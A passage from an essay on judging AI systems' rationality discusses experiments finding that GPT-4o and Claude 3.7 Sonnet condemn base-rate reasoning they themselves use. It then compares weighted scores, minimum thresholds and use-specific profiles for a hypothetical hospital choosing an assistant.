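Experiments by Vitali and Banaji (2026) seem to show a sharper conflict, between following the evidence and being fair. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) had reported that people use *base rates*, meaning how common something is in a group, to guess a stranger's job from the stranger's sex, and then condemn others for doing the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this behavior in five experiments with over 5,000 trials.

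One experiment tested the models' own reasoning by describing a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. On average, GPT-4o gave the man a 72% chance of being the doctor, Claude gave him 64%, and people gave him 70%. After being told that the man (or, in other conversations, the woman) had performed surgery, the models raised that person's chance of being the doctor to between 95% and 99%, close to what Bayes' rule required given their other answers.

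Three pilot experiments tested how the models judged someone else's statement. The models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. When asked for their own view in the first pilot, both models always answered that the two were equally likely, as did 93% of people. The models and the people then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Claude nearly always gave the lowest rating on all four, while GPT-4o averaged 1.8 and people 2.3.

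The second pilot changed the jobs to butcher, firefighter and construction worker. People became more lenient, but the models still condemned Person X strongly. In the third pilot, the models had an imaginary 30 cents to share with Person X. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who called the man and woman equally likely, and nothing to one who favoured the man. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both.

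The final experiment combined both tasks in one conversation, repeated 840 times with each model. The models first read about a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. They then learned that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control and estimated the chance that this person was the pilot. After some trivia questions, they rated Person X's statement about the surgeons. The table compares the models with 348 people from the 2019 study.

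| | Chance that the man is the pilot, if he made the call | Chance that the woman is the pilot, if she made the call | Average rating of Person X (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.7% | 67.8% | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 92.1% | 2.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 95.5% | 1.01 |

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned reasoning they had just used themselves, and did so more harshly than people.

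### Whether the models erred or two norms conflicted

The models' other answers complicate this conclusion. In the first experiment, Claude always answered that no nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time. If that is true, anyone who performs surgery is a doctor, regardless of sex, so by the models' own figures Person X was wrong and a low mark for accuracy was fair.

Person X would be right if a few nurses did operate. Suppose 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, and start from a 73% chance that the man is the doctor. Learning that he operated raises this to about 99%, while learning that the woman operated raises her chance of being the doctor from 27% to only 92%. Most people in the 2019 study thought that some nurses operate, and they gave a man who had operated an 86% chance of being the doctor, compared with 78% for a woman. In the surgery case,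 the charge of hypocrisy therefore applies better to people than to the models.

The models look worse in the airline case. They nearly always said that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, so whoever made the call had to be the pilot. Yet they rated the woman 4 to 6 percentage points less likely than the man to be the pilot. They were inconsistent, but their mistake was doubting that the woman was the pilot, not giving Person X a lower rating for accuracy.

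Fairness could explain some of the condemnation. A receptionist who assumes a female surgeon is a nurse may be making the likelier guess, but she still wrongs the surgeon. A model could, without contradiction, treat a base rate as accurate and judging a particular woman by it as unfair. Ordinary language allows for this distinction. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* examined whether laypeople recognise reasonableness, a fairness-oriented standard, alongside a self-interested one. When participants described sound judgement, "rational" and "reasonable" mostly belonged to distinct themes.

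However, fairness can't explain why the models also gave Person X such low marks for intelligence. They treated claims about butchers just as harshly, which suggests a fixed reaction to any statement of this kind. Vitali and Banaji consider the objection that a model may simply have taken Person X to be prejudiced. They reply that, whatever the cause, the model's condemnation contradicts its earlier judgement. That reply is too strong, because the two judgements concerned different cases, and giving a percentage on request differs from volunteering an opinion about someone.

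A cleaner experiment would keep the case the same, attribute the model's own percentages to Person X, and ask separately whether the percentages were accurate and whether it was fair to state them. The model would be making an error if it called its own figures inaccurate, but applying separate norms for accuracy and fairness if it called them accurate but unfair to state. Both models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment should also include newer ones.

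The example also shows how averaging scores can settle a moral question by accident. A model might gain points on a fairness test for condemning Person X and lose points for it on a consistency test. Whether the condemnation raised the overall score would then depend on which test had more questions.

### Making one standard basic

If one standard explained why the others mattered, it could settle conflicts between them without weights. Coherence is one candidate, since it is hard to say what a system believes or wants if its answers constantly contradict one another. But this only makes coherence a precondition for judging a system, and Andrews himself denies that it is enough.

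Responding correctly to reasons is a stronger candidate for the basic standard. Evidence is a reason for belief, the success of a method is a reason to use it, and a patient's right to know is a reason to tell her the risks. On this view, Ash and Birch each respond well to some reasons and badly to others. The hospital still has to decide which failures are worse, so this standard doesn't solve the problem of weights. Leaving out moral reasons would make the comparison easier, but then an assistant that skilfully misled patients could count as fully rational.

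### Weighing everything together

An *all-things-considered judgement* reaches one conclusion from every relevant kind of reason. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes how to make such a judgement about an AI system's conduct by identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them. These can include legal reasons and reasons of etiquette as well as moral ones. For example, taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally acceptable but illegal, and standing in the middle of an escalator may merely be rude.

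People make such judgements all the time, and the hospital can't avoid making one when it decides whether to buy. But reasonable people disagree about how strong each reason is and about how different kinds of reasons interact, such as whether a moral reason always overrides a legal one. Steingrüber and Baum explain that some would respond to this disagreement with a political justification, letting the people affected decide. For example, patients and staff could vote on how much weight the hospital should give each reason. The vote might make the weights legitimate, but the voters could still be wrong about what matters. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone.

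This approach also works better for a particular decision than for a whole system. The assistant can weigh the reasons for telling a particular patient about a particular risk, but a verdict on its rationality in general would have to cover patients, novelists and stock traders, and different reasons matter for each.

### Requiring a minimum on each standard

The hospital could set a minimum score for each standard and reject any system that fell below one, so that a high score on one standard couldn't make up for a low score on another. If the minimum were 60 points on every standard, the hospital would reject both Ash and Birch. STEER allows a similar check because it records a model's worst accuracy across subjects as well as its average. When GPT-4 Turbo had to choose the option with the highest expected utility, it did worst on questions about medical treatments. A good average could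 have hidden this from the hospital.

Setting a minimum score for each standard removes the need to trade one standard against another, but someone still has to choose the minimums. If the minimum is 60, a system that scores 59 fails even though it is hardly worse than one that scores 60. A good system also becomes more likely to fail by chance as the number of tests grows. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. If one test requires a system to use every informative base rate and another forbids it to use a person's sex, no system can pass both when sex is informative.

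### A profile for a stated use

The hospital could instead skip the overall verdict and publish all five scores, along with the use it has in mind. A buyer would then have the information she needs, and the surgeon could choose Birch while the research team chooses Ash.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar dispute about intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity on which researchers can rank any two systems, while pluralists think it consists of many capacities tied to particular settings. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks work better.

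Oldenburg and colleagues recognise that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that works somewhere counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The same could happen to "rational" if a system counted as rational whenever its profile was good enough for just one use. A vendor could also define the use so narrowly that it excludes every test its product fails. Independent testers could prevent this by deciding on the use and the tests before they see any results.

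The hospital's most defensible approach is to combine profiles with minimums. It would state what the system is for, decide which failures no strength could offset, set minimum scores to rule those out, and publish the remaining scores without averaging them. It could still call one system more rational than another if the first did at least as well on every standard and better on at least one. Many pairs of systems would remain unranked, as with the woman who had no preference between two jobs.

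### Evidence that would bear on the choice

If systems that did well on one standard nearly always did well on the rest, the choice of weights would rarely matter. *Rationality Check!* found mostly positive correlations between its domains, though practical psychology, which includes controlling one's emotions, correlated much less with the others. This only modestly supports using a single score, because the models varied widely in size and the larger ones tended to do better at most things. Similarly, reading ability and running speed are correlated among children aged 6 to 16 because both improve with age, but a good reader isn't necessarily fast for her age. Researchers would learn more by comparing models of similar general ability.

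Moral reasoning may be separate from other reasoning abilities. *MoReBench* (2025) scored models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 human-written criteria. It found that neither scaling laws, which relate performance to model size and training, nor existing reasoning benchmarks easily predicted the results. A high score for coherence or mathematics may therefore be weak evidence that an assistant will notice when a frightened patient has misunderstood her choices.

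Even if scores on the standards correlated perfectly, the standards could still be different norms. The correlation would show only that evaluators rarely have to choose between them when judging current systems. It would be more useful to test whether the scores predict harm. Several hospitals could score their assistants in advance, record bad advice and injuries over a year, and compare the scores with the outcomes. They would have to allow for how ill the patients were and how closely surgeons checked the advice.

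If one overall score predicted harm as well as the full set of scores did in hospitals, schools and banks, there would be a good practical reason to use it. If harm depended mainly on a system's lowest score, setting a minimum for each standard would make more sense. If coherence predicted losses at a bank while openness to questions predicted injuries at a hospital, buyers would do better with a separate score for each standard. None of the benchmarks described here has recorded harm in use, so their scores can't yet show which approach is best.
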